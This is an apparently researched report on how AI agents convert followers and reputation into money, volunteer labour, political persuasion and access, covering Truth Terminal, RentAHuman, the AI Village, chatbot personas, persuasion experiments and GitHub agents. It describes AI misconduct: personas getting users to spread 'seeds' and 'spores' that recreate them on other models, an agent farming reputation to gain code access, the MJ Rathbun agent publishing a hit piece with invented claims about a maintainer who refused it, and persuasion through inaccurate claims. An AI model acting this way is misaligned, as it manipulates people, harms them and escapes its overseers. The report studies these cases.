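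Part of the proceeds went into more GOAT, and the later collapse probably wiped out most of that money. According to ChainCatcher, Ayrey said the bot's new foundation could afford to hire a team, make grants and buy computer chips. The joke account had brought in this money within about six months, although Ayrey controlled the wallet and people made the deal.

The income also brought problems. A hacker broke into Ayrey's accounts, used them to promote fraudulent coins and gambled away the money. Promoters pestered the bot constantly, and it once posted about a token because someone had threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually gave up some possible income to protect the bot, building a filter that reduced its contact with the cryptocurrency crowd in its audience.

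### How much Ayrey selected

Ayrey made some of the decisions to publish Truth Terminal's posts, although its earnings are often described as the achievement of an AI acting alone. According to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*, Ayrey says that the bot writes all its own posts and that he does not insert messages into its prompts. The Information also reports that it promoted GOAT without prompting from him.

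Ayrey told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that he selects among branches of Truth Terminal's output, finds the salient parts and steers towards novelty. Lazar reports that Ayrey filtered out racist material and chose which posts the bot replied to. In *Slop World*, Ayrey mentions things he doesn't let it tweet. The bot also received credit for practical work that people did. For example, Ayrey said it had created a website for GOAT, but Protos' *Crypto’s most popular AI ‘bot’ Truth Terminal can’t launch its own website* found that it had not.

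Choosing among drafts can greatly improve an account without changing a word. If each draft has a 10% chance of being funny, a person who picks from ten has a 65% chance of finding at least one funny one. Ayrey hasn't said how many branches he typically chose from, so nobody can tell how much of the bot's appeal came from his taste. The fairest description is that the model supplied the words and the persona, and Ayrey acted as its editor and business manager.

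On 20 October 2024 the bot misspelled "groups", and many followers concluded that a person must be writing the posts. GOAT fell by nearly 60%, losing more than $150 million in market value. It partly recovered after Ayrey explained that the bot's spelling got worse the longer it read X. Much of the token's value therefore depended on the belief that a bot wrote the posts, which the public had no good way to check.

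### The same conversion with a human following

Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* suggests that AI generally attracts a lot of attention but too little money, and that memecoins could help. The Trump family's tokens give a better idea of where the money comes from, because the sums are larger and the records more complete.

Donald Trump announced the $TRUMP memecoin to his followers on X and Truth Social three days before his second inauguration, in January 2025. *Close to a million investors of the Trump memecoin lost a collective $3.8 billion* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports an analysis of trading records by the firm Nansen. Of the 1.48 million wallets that bought the token, 988,905 had lost a total of $3.81 billion by the end of June 2026. Fewer than 500,000 wallets had made money, about $4 billion in total, and most of those had bought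 in the first hours. The similar totals suggest that the token mainly moved money from later buyers to earlier ones. By July 2026 the price had fallen 97% from its peak.

Even so, Trump disclosed $636 million in income from the token, or about $430 for every wallet that bought it. That is more than 20 times the $20 payment assumed for a simple appeal, though one person may own several wallets and few people have a following like a president's. People who would never donate $430 may well spend it on something they expect to sell for more. The token's website describes it as an expression of support, not an investment, but many buyers hoped the price would rise.

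How much a famous person or agent earns from a token depends heavily on the terms. Trump's affiliates own about 80% of his token's supply, and he also earns a fee on every trade, whether the price rises or falls. Truth Terminal received 0.2% of GOAT. Lobstar Wilde received 5% of its token and the trading fees, which helped bring its wallet to more than $300,000 when it had 17,000 followers. At one cent per follower, an ordinary appeal to the same audience would have raised $170.

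Early traders can also take much of the gain. Melania Trump launched her own coin two days after her husband's, and Fortune (2025) followed a group of wallets that sold 81% of their coins within 12 hours of the public launch. One of them had bought $681,000 of the coin 64 seconds before the announcement and made about $43 million in four days. The coin lost 98% of its peak value within four months. An AI agent that endorses a token may similarly use up its followers' goodwill while most of the gain goes to people it has never dealt with.

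Ayrey held 1.25 million GOAT, worth more than $800,000 in late October 2024, and said he had not traded any. But an operator who owns a token and chooses what a popular agent posts has a reason to favour posts that raise the token's price, and followers would find this hard to notice.

### The agents that earned nothing

Truth Terminal and Lobstar Wilde are well known because they made money, so survivorship bias makes them poor guides to what a typical agent earns. Scammers and fans made thousands of coins in Truth Terminal's honour, but most retellings focus on the one or two that reached a billion dollars. Most also leave out Fi, which had an X account, an audience and a coin at about the same time.

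A few large successes can raise the average even when almost everyone fails. If 1,000 operators launched similar agents and one made $2 million while the others made nothing, the average would be $2,000 and the median would be zero, before subtracting the cost of running all 1,000 agents. For a fair estimate, researchers would need to choose the agents before anyone knew which would succeed, then record how much each one spent and how much cash it took in.

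amistrongeryet adds that many impressive AI stories turn out to be flukes or depend on novelty, and only one agent can be the first AI millionaire. Lobstar Wilde is some evidence against the second explanation, since strangers launched a token for it and traded it eagerly more than a year after GOAT. But Pash gave it $50,000 to start with and its most valuable publicity came from an accident, which another operator could not easily plan.

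## Will people work for an AI agent because they follow or trust it?

Some people work for AI agents for pay, others volunteer because they like an agent or the project behind it, and a few help because they believe they have a relationship with it. An unknown agent could pay for help just as well, so only unpaid help shows that people work for an agent because they follow or trust it. Paid work is still a useful benchmark for what the same help would cost.

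### Hired workers on RentAHuman

RentAHuman opened in February 2026 as a marketplace where AI agents could hire people for errands and online tasks. An agent posts a task through a software connection, people apply, and the site holds the payment until someone finishes the job. According to the founder's profile at the startup investor Y Combinator, the site reached 500,000 users and revenue of $20,000 a month within two weeks.

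Far fewer people found work than registered. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers all 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February, when the site reported 539,000 registered workers. The tasks had places for 12,049 people, and requesters had filled between 0.8% and 2.4% of those places, depending on which of the paper's inconsistent counts is right. The higher figure is about 295 filled places, or one for every 1,800 registered workers.

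The number of people who got paid is probably lower still. Of the 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 had no worker recorded. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, offered to work for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material for an AI startup, then sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated.

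It is unclear how many of the employers were AI agents. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Requesters had cancelled 531 of them. Of the 779 that advertised a real task, only 72 labelled the requester as an agent or bot, and those came from 20 display names. The labels are unreliable, though. In February, 300 of the 303 tasks labelled the requester as human, although a third of the tasks had arrived through channels meant for software, which people can also use.

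Some of the demand was for publicity. Futurism's *Liberation Day* reports that holding signs in public became the usual job on RentAHuman, and that one man stood at a Tokyo crossing with a sign saying an AI had hired him. Sign-ups slowed after the first weeks. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) puts total sign-ups at 776,000 in July, and RentAHuman's front page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises just over 787,000 profiles.

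RentAHuman had too few employers for its workers. The median task in February paid $25 and drew 29 applications, so an agent with a little money could find willing workers who had never heard of it. A good reputation might still help an agent hire people for less, since applicants have little way to tell which requesters will pay.

### Volunteers at the AI Village

The AI Village is a better test of unpaid help. In this public experiment, run by AI Digest, several AI agents pursue a shared goal, each with its own computer and internet access. In 2025 anyone could watch the agents and talk to them in a group chat.

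The agents' first goal was to raise money for charity. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the successful work over 30 days, including a donation page, a Twitter account and a press release. The agents' own final appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, lists $1,481 from 17 supporters of one charity and $503 from nine supporters of another, against a combined goal of $7,000. At most 26 people therefore gave, with an average of at least $76 each. Visitors to the chat also helped by correcting mistakes, such as an email address that Claude had made up for thanking donors, but others got the agents to make video games and watch cat videos.

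More capable agents ran a second fundraiser in 2026 and raised only $510. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes this mainly to a smaller human audience, because the people watching had been the main donors in 2025. By 2026 the chat was closed to humans and an AI fundraiser was less of a novelty. According to Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, the staff also restricted unsolicited outreach to people. Several things changed at once, so nobody can say how much each mattered, but the agents' ability was clearly not the main attraction for donors. *AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities* suggests that some people may have given in 2025 out of pity, which would make the money a poor measure of trust.

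For their next goal, the agents wrote an interactive story and tried to gather 100 people to celebrate it. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how they asked for help:

- They sent eight emails to venues in 26 days. One venue wanted $7,500, and the agents had no money.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked the staff to telephone a library. A visitor to the chat offered to do it, then found that the agents could book online.
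- The staff told them to give up on venues and use a park, and supplied someone to livestream the event.
- Claude Opus 4 emailed two people who had signed up to attend, asking them to host, and both agreed. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already found a host, Larissa Schiavo, by posting a request on Twitter.

Twenty-three people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco on 18 June 2025. Schiavo read the story aloud, counted the audience's votes on what should happen next and told the agents when part of the plot was missing.

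Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more than 400 followers by then, but that explains only part of the turnout. Schiavo writes in *PRIMARY HOPE* that most of those who came were people she knew, including her fiancé and one of her bosses, or others interested in AI safety. She worked with Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious, and was already vaguely aware of the AI Village. She volunteered mostly out of curiosity, but also to set a precedent for people treating AI agents' requests in good faith. She later saw that the agents had listed her as their "PRIMARY HOPE", and admits she was flattered.

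The project's fame and its ties to people in AI safety therefore probably mattered more than any agent's personal reputation. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), which covers another of the project's goals, reports that the agents emailed more than 50 charities that October and received no replies. The true reply rate could have been as high as about 6%, and charities are busier than curious people in San Francisco. But the agents did much better with people who were already paying attention to them.

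### Users who spread chatbot personas

A chatbot may also get help from someone who has come to see it as a friend, a partner or a newly awakened mind. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes users who worked, often for months, on behalf of chatbot personas they saw this way. Most cases began in spring 2025 with GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model. The user came to believe they had "awakened" a persona, introduced it on Reddit and began posting its writing, much of it about spirals and self-awareness.

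Users' work included setting up forums and websites, campaigning for AI rights, and pasting messages between chatbots so that two personas could talk. They also circulated "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and wrote "spores", which are files that let a particular persona start again elsewhere, sometimes on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds, and about half worked even on the newer ChatGPT 5, so the users' work could produce more personas of the same kind.

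Lopez found the cases by reading hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand. In the comments under the essay, Lopez reports recording 115 cases and guesses that the total is between 2,000 and tens of thousands. That guess isn't based on a representative sample, since the search would have missed people who ignored a persona's requests or helped it in private. Lopez assumes that ChatGPT has 190 million daily users, so even 10,000 cases would be only one in 19,000. Lopez also names heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but had no comparison group of other chatbot users.

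The cases are also weak evidence of what the personas intended. Lopez found few transcripts, so it is usually impossible to tell whether the user or the chatbot first suggested a project. In those transcripts, users had often begun by pasting in a seed, which suggests that some were looking for this kind of persona from the start.

Selection could produce the same pattern even if the personas intend nothing. Suppose chatbots produce many kinds of persona at random, and a few encourage their users to post. Those few will appear all over Reddit, other users will copy them, and the rest will stay in private chats. Lopez thinks something like this is the most likely explanation but takes seriously the possibility that the personas act deliberately. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, objects that talk of parasites has so far been mostly descriptive and asks what predictions follow from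 the comparison.

Another commenter on Lopez's essay thought the users might be acting out of ordinary altruism, posting strange texts because they believed a sentient being was in trouble. Lopez replied that the personas also gave users an inflated sense of their own importance. Both explanations can be true, and in both the user works for the persona because of what they believe about it.

These people worked for a persona because they trusted it. Public reputation played little part, since a persona might have only one devoted user. No single persona is known to have directed a large workforce. The work also depended on OpenAI's decisions. Lopez saw activity fall in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, although users soon campaigned successfully for its return.

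### How unpaid help compares with paid work

An employer who pays for work can more easily specify how it is done. On RentAHuman, employers can set the place, the time and the evidence required. YeckehZaare found that they asked for photographs in 37% of the tasks and proof of identity in 31%. A volunteer is freer to change the plan. When the AI Village agents proposed a second party with cake, Schiavo offered to spend $100 on supplies but joked that she would veto any request for whale milk.

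Money also gives an agent a wider choice of skills. Schiavo suited the job unusually well because she liked public speaking, knew the Claude models from her work and brought her own satellite internet connection to a park with poor reception. An agent cannot count on having a follower like her who is free the next evening. People with no devotion to an employer will also do improper work for pay. Mehta and Deshkumar found an offer of $60 an hour to impersonate a software engineer in job interviews and daily meetings, and a related listing drew 72 applications.

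Paid work is not always more reliable, as RentAHuman's unpaid applicants discovered. Volunteers also vary widely in reliability. While the agents were offline, Schiavo confirmed three times that she would come, and she arrived on time. But AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026), an AI-written account of a second San Francisco event, reports that more than 70 people signed up and 15 came.

People who feel attached to a persona may work for longest. Some of Lopez's users kept posting for months even as moderators removed their messages. But this persistence can seriously harm the helper. One commenter on Lopez's essay described an episode lasting from April to late June 2025, with delusions of grandeur and little appetite, and another reader urged them to see a psychologist because it sounded like mania. Most of the work Lopez describes spread or defended personas, so it is little evidence that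 an agent could redirect such people to a practical job.

An agent might have paid about $100 for a few hours of hosting on RentAHuman. That is a small return on 400 followers, but the hosting was worth much more to agents with no budget or credit card.

### Whether agents will always need people

Agents may need human helpers only because they lack bodies and legal standing. If so, capable robots and a change in the law would make followers' labour much less valuable. Evidence from the AI Village partly supports this. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) reports that several venues required permits or registered charity status. By the 2026 event, the staff had assigned Schiavo to help, and she signed the rental agreement and did the shopping. A robot could do the shopping, and an agent with legal standing could sign the agreement itself.

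An agent's own legal standing may matter less than it seems, because the agent can often rely on its operator's. JURIST points out that no legal system recognises the agents on RentAHuman as persons, but a company that operates an agent can already sign contracts and open accounts for it. The agent then needs its operator's cooperation more than it needs followers.

Lacking a body is also only part of why agents need people. About half of the tasks that YeckehZaare examined, and a quarter of those labelled as coming from agents or bots, required no action in the physical world. Some tasks require a person's identity. For example, requesters paid people to follow social media accounts because platforms try to detect and remove bots. Attendance is similar, since the agents wanted 100 people at their party and robots would not have met that goal. Better technology would not remove the need for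 people in such tasks, because their purpose depends on a human doing them.

An agent would need outside helpers most if its operator opposed what it was doing, because it could not use the operator's money or signature. The AI Village provides little evidence about whether people would help in that situation, since its staff supported the agents throughout.

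## Can an AI agent's credibility become political influence?

People who would help an AI agent host a party may not let it influence how they vote. Political influence can mean changing opinions, moving votes, organising pressure on people in power or holding office, and an agent that succeeds at one of these may fail at another. Someone who changes their mind about a policy may still vote for the same party because they care more about other issues. Their vote also counts only if they are eligible and turn out. Political pressure requires people to act together towards the same decision-maker, but a small, committed group can do this even if most people's opinions stay the same. Holding office depends on law as well as support, and a government can appoint somebody who has no followers.

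### What an audience was worth to two famous people

Before the 2008 Democratic presidential primary, the talk show host Oprah Winfrey endorsed Barack Obama. In *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?*, Garthwaite and Moore estimated the effect by comparing places with different levels of subscriptions to her magazine and sales of books she recommended. According to the summary in CBS News' *A Million Votes For Obama*, a 10% difference in a county's magazine circulation was associated with a difference of about 0.2 percentage points in Obama's vote share and 0.06 points in turnout.

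To account for the possibility that Winfrey's readers would have preferred Obama anyway, Garthwaite and Moore controlled for age, race, income and unemployment. They also found no link between her readership and Obama's results in earlier elections. Marginal Revolution's *The Power of Oprah to help Obama* (2008) repeats their estimate of about one million additional votes. This total is less certain than the local pattern because it depends on what would have happened without any endorsement. CBS News reports that Moore put less emphasis on the exact number.

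Other stars' endorsements have had less effect. A 2010 North Carolina State University study, cited by KQED, found that endorsements by George Clooney and Angelina Jolie did not help candidates. One possible reason for the difference is that Winfrey's audience was already used to acting on her recommendations, and fame without that habit may have little influence on voters.

Fidias Panayiotou, a Cypriot YouTuber, won office himself rather than moving votes to another candidate as Winfrey did. In June 2024, aged 24 and without a party or political experience, he stood for the European Parliament. He won 19.36% of the Cypriot vote, enough for one of the country's six seats (European Parliament, *Breakdown of national parties and political groups*). To Vima (2024) reports that he received 71,330 votes and had about 2.6 million YouTube subscribers.

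That is one vote for every 36 subscribers, but the ratio is a poor measure of his appeal. He had about seven times as many subscribers as there were votes cast in Cyprus, so most of them cannot have voted there. ABC News' *2 political outliers claim seats in European Parliament* attributes his win to both his online popularity and public anger at political elites, and Kaymak (2024) notes that he gained at the expense of the left-wing party AKEL. His fame made it easy for him to reach voters who already wanted an alternative. He then began building an organisation. His movement, Direct Democracy, chooses its candidates through a digital platform, according to DW's *YouTuber in Cyprus takes direct democracy push to polls* (2026).

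### How far a conversation can move opinions

Two large studies published in December 2025, in Science and Nature, tested whether talking to an AI can change political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the Science study, asked UK adults how far they agreed with a political statement before and after a conversation of about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side. The study collected 76,977 responses on 707 issues. Compared with a control group, the average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

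In the Nature study, Lin and colleagues tested support for candidates, which seems harder to change. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and support moved by around two or three points out of 100 (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). 404 Media reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, four times the effect of video advertisements in the two previous elections.

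Effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports shifts of up to 10 points, and about one participant in ten changed their stated vote. Opinions also moved by more than 10 points on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, probably because fewer people had firm views on it. But these are answers to survey questions, and nobody observed how the participants voted.

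Most of the change also fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, and contacted participants again up to ten months later.

| Experiment | Persuader | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | AI | One month | About a third |
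| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | AI (GPT-4o) | One month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | AI | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | People | 5–10 months | 5%, too little to distinguish from zero |

In the longest follow-up, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is small, but the effect of a conversation shortly before an election would have less time to wear off.

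The AI's persuasiveness seems to come mainly from the number of factual claims it makes. In the 2025 study, models told to provide information were 27% more persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. In the 2026 study, AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

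The claims do not have to be true to persuade people. Fact-checking in the 2025 study rated 81% of claims as accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o the figure was only 62% when it was told to emphasise information, compared with 78% otherwise. Instructing another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a side effect of producing so many claims. Listeners were bad at noticing false claims. In the 2026 study, the share of claims that were false had almost no relationship with whether people thought their partner had lied.

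An AI with no reputation can persuade strangers by giving them a large number of arguments. To measure how much a good reputation adds to an AI's political influence, researchers would need to find out how much more persuasive it makes the AI than the arguments alone.

### From opinions to action

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can get people to sign petitions. Models talked to UK adults about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

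The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Of eight strategies, providing information was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies produced the most signatures, at 23.7 points. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the petition, while opinions changed mostly among people who did not. Across the 15 versions of the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05, though 15 versions are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

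An agent with sympathetic followers could therefore generate political pressure without changing anyone's mind. But signing a petition takes little effort, and campaign groups had already written these petitions and chosen their demands. An agent that organised its own campaign would also have to keep people involved. In the study of expert persuaders, an AI raised much more for Save the Children than professional canvassers did, but it had no detectable effect when participants chose whether to donate again about four and a half months later. ChatGPT users campaigned for the return of GPT-4o, but that does not show that the AI organised them.

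### What existing trust adds

Participants in these experiments met an unfamiliar AI in a paid study. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) reports that those in Lin and colleagues' study knew the AI would try to persuade them. The results therefore measure persuasion without accumulated trust. They could underestimate the influence of an assistant that someone has relied on for a year. They could also overestimate influence outside a study, where people can stop reading and might learn to discount an assistant that keeps pushing one side.

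Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied an assistant's track record on questions about science, logic and probability, not politics. Each participant discussed five questions with the assistant. The first four conversations gave it a record of being right or wrong, and the fifth tested whether the participant would follow its advice. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed helpful assistants 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without that feedback, a good record gave assistants no advantage, and participants followed helpful ones 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%.

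Trust was also high from the start rather than building up gradually, and it fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. This could matter a great deal in politics, where voters rarely get such evidence. Someone can check overnight whether an assistant's computer code works, but may wait years to see whether it was right about a tax cut, and even then people will disagree about what caused the outcome. An AI that gives political advice may therefore keep the trust it earned by helping with other things. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

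Trust may also carry over from one AI to another. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), a month-long study, found that people's feelings about their own AI companions strongly predicted how they saw a new, generic chatbot. Participants in the persuasion studies may therefore have had some trust in the AI before they first used it.

Other experiments tried to lower people's trust in the AI before a political conversation. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT argued with 2,144 Americans about economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest warning reduced the change in their beliefs by 28%. Among people who strongly held the mistaken belief, the share who completely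 reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. Participants who had read the warning also wrote more and argued back more.

Even with the strongest warning, ChatGPT kept nearly three quarters of its persuasive effect. In Hovland and Weiss's 1951 experiment, distrusted sources had less than a third of the effect of trusted ones. The comparison is rough, since a short warning is much weaker than the reputation that Pravda, one of the distrusted sources, had among American students. Conversation may also make the source matter less, because a chatbot, unlike a printed article, can answer a sceptic's objections.

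Where an AI comes from may matter even less. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 Americans talk to the same model but told them it was either American or Chinese. At first, people were less likely to think the "Chinese" chatbot had good intentions, but it changed their opinions about as much as the "American" one. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), chatbots with a political leaning changed users' trust in both true and false headlines, whether or not the chatbot shared the user's politics.

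Warnings about persuasion may work better than labels showing where a message came from. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that people read just before the conversation. Together, these experiments suggest that distrust weakens an AI's political persuasion but doesn't stop it. They provide less evidence about how much long-standing trust would strengthen it. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of persuasive conversations with 770 Italians over four rounds, should help researchers study repeated contact, although a regular user talks to an AI far more than four times a month.

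### Whose influence an AI persona carries

AI-generated political influencers have gained large audiences. Jessica Foster, a fictional American soldier pictured beside Donald Trump and fighter jets, gained more than a million Instagram followers in four months (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Diaz (2026) reports in *Popular MAGA influencer is an AI foot fetish model* that an anonymous operator used the account to direct conservative men to a page selling sexual content.

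The persona attracted attention, but the operator decided how to use it, and there is no sign that an AI agent set the account's aims. There is also little evidence that Foster changed anyone's politics, since the account appealed to people who already admired Trump. The operator made money from their existing loyalty, and they would probably have left if Foster had endorsed a Democrat. Foster's following was also easy to replace. NDTV's *MAGA Fell In Love With A Blonde US Army Soldier* reports that similar accounts appeared after the original came down.

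Emily Hart was a smaller version of the same business. The OECD's *AI-Generated Influencer 'Emily Hart' Used to Scam MAGA Supporters* (2026) identifies the operator as a 22-year-old medical student in India who created the persona with Google's Gemini and earned money from subscriptions and merchandise. The operator's control was also limited, because a platform ban ended the account.

AI can also write scripts for people to deliver on camera. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes a video business whose "ghost creators" reached millions of viewers with nearly identical attacks on Democrats. Viewers may have trusted the actors, but the business chose the message and could hire someone else to deliver it. The videos' reach is not evidence that they changed how people voted.

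AI candidates have done much worse than Fidias. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion with an AI version of himself called AI Steve, which answered voters' questions and collected their policy ideas. The campaign attracted press attention around the world but only 179 votes. Endacott was the legal candidate, so he would have held the seat and any power that came with it. AI Steve had publicity but no established following like the one Fidias had spent five years building.

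Diella, an AI system in Albania, received a government title without winning any votes. It began as a virtual assistant on the state's website for public services, and in September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister who would handle public procurement and make tenders free of corruption. But the presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so the government held the authority and could change or remove Diella as it wished.

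In this case, the government may have gained credibility from Diella. Software has no use for bribes, so a government with a reputation for corruption may look cleaner if software appears to award its contracts. But people still choose the system's instructions and data, and one of those people could favour a particular company.

### A trusted assistant or a persona with followers

One view is that a trusted assistant used by millions of people matters more politically than any persona with followers. It reaches people who would never follow a political account, and they come to it with questions. Jones and colleagues cite a 2025 figure of more than 700 million weekly users for ChatGPT. Reach can easily outweigh persuasiveness:

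votes moved = eligible voters reached × net share who vote differently as a result

Suppose an assistant talks with 5 million eligible voters about an election and changes a net 0.2% of their votes, or 10,000 votes. Now suppose a persona has a million followers, half of whom can vote in the election, and 10% of those eligible followers see its appeal for votes. At the same rate, it would change 100 votes. To match the assistant, it would have to change the votes of 20% of the people it reached. All these rates are assumptions, but 20% would be far above anything political advertising achieves.

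The developer would hold most of this influence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that companies could decide which positions their models will argue for, and that this would give them power even if everyone had equal access. Developers can also make a model more persuasive without changing its name. In the 2025 study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was about three points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and users might have noticed only that it was better at conversation.

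The opposing view is that political attitudes are hard to change. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point. The AI experiments found larger effects, but their participants were paid for their attention. The conversations in the 2026 comparison with experts typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people may choose to argue with an assistant about politics for that long. In a real campaign, voters would also hear from friends, newspapers and the other side, possibly through a rival company's assistant.

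This is a good reason to expect small effects, but a small effect can decide a close election if the assistant reaches enough people. The first view is therefore more convincing for opinions and votes. Personas may have the advantage when a campaign needs committed people rather than large numbers. In the petition experiments, the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters, and a persona's followers are often supporters already. Under rules like those in Cyprus, someone can also win office with a fifth of the vote.

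An assistant also risks losing more trust by taking sides. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who had read about ChatGPT's supposed bias trusted AI less and were less willing to let it challenge their opinions again. A developer that tilted its assistant towards one party could therefore lose the trust that made the assistant influential. But this would happen only if somebody noticed, and a change in 0.2% of votes would be very hard to detect.

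## Can a good record win an agent access and authority?

Access to a company's accounts or a program's code requires somebody's permission, whereas anyone can try to persuade the public. Organisations usually grant access in steps. A trainee surgeon closes wounds before operating alone, and a new loan officer approves small loans before large ones. At each step the organisation sees more of the person's work and lets them do something riskier. The last step is often authority over others, such as checking their work or deciding whom to admit.

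A simple calculation explains the steps. Suppose good conduct would bring the organisation a benefit B, bad conduct would cost it L, and the chance of good conduct is p. Granting access is worthwhile on average only if

p > L / (B + L)

For access to be worth granting, the probability that the agent succeeds (p) has to be above 90% if the loss from failure (L) would be nine times the benefit of success, and above 99.9% if it would be 999 times the benefit. A good record raises the organisation's estimate of p, and supervision lowers L by catching mistakes early.

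The way a good record wins access and authority is easiest to see in open-source software, because the code and the history of who wrote it are public. On GitHub, the main site for such projects, a newcomer proposes a change by opening a pull request. A maintainer, who has the right to alter the project's code, reviews the change and either merges it or closes the request. Maintainers may ask someone who repeatedly does good work to review other people's changes, and later to become a maintainer.

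### Kai Gritun's first two weeks

An agent called Kai Gritun took the first of these steps quickly. Its GitHub account dates from 1 February 2026, and within two weeks it had opened 103 pull requests across 95 code repositories. Maintainers had merged some of them. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that the agent then emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains a database called PouchDB and works for the security company Socket. It introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent, cited "6+ merged PRs on OpenClaw" and asked for work on important projects. Kai Gritun also advertised paid help with setting up and running OpenClaw, and merged work on that project is an obvious credential for selling such help.

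Socket calls this reputation farming, meaning that an account generates activity to look trustworthy. The company found nothing malicious in the code, which had passed human review, and accepted that it had improved the projects. A human freelancer who fixes bugs to attract clients does much the same. Socket worries about what such a record could lead to, because many programs share the same open-source components, and anyone who can alter a popular component can reach every program that includes it. People have already abused patiently built trust in this way, as in the xz-utils case.

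There is no report that any project gave Kai Gritun maintainer rights, and its record was a poor basis for granting them. The agent averaged about seven pull requests a day but barely more than one per repository, so most of the maintainers involved had seen only one piece of its work. Someone hoping to become a maintainer would normally contribute to the same project many times. The agent's record was better suited to impressing strangers, who would see a list of well-known projects.

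### The dispute at matplotlib

Another agent, MJ Rathbun, failed at the first step the same February and attacked the person who had turned it down. It ran on OpenClaw, and its operator had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software. It proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a charting tool with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because matplotlib requires a human contributor who can show they understand the change.

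The agent researched Shambaugh and published a 1,100-word post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his own position. In his account, which Longterm Wiki has partly copied, Shambaugh adds that the agent presented invented details as fact. The agent also left him a message on GitHub, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduces: "Judge the code, not the coder."

That slogan is reasonable, because a good change benefits a program's users whoever wrote it. Python's developers partly agree. Their *Guidelines for using AI tools* allow maintainers to close unproductive contributions whether or not AI helped write them.

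Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, replies that reviewing code takes volunteers' time and that this easy task, labelled "good first issue", was meant to help beginners join the project. He had spent longer describing the task than he would have needed to do it himself, and he considers that effort wasted on a short-lived agent. An agent with stored memory might keep some of the lesson, but it would still have taken a beginner's place. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to merge anyway.

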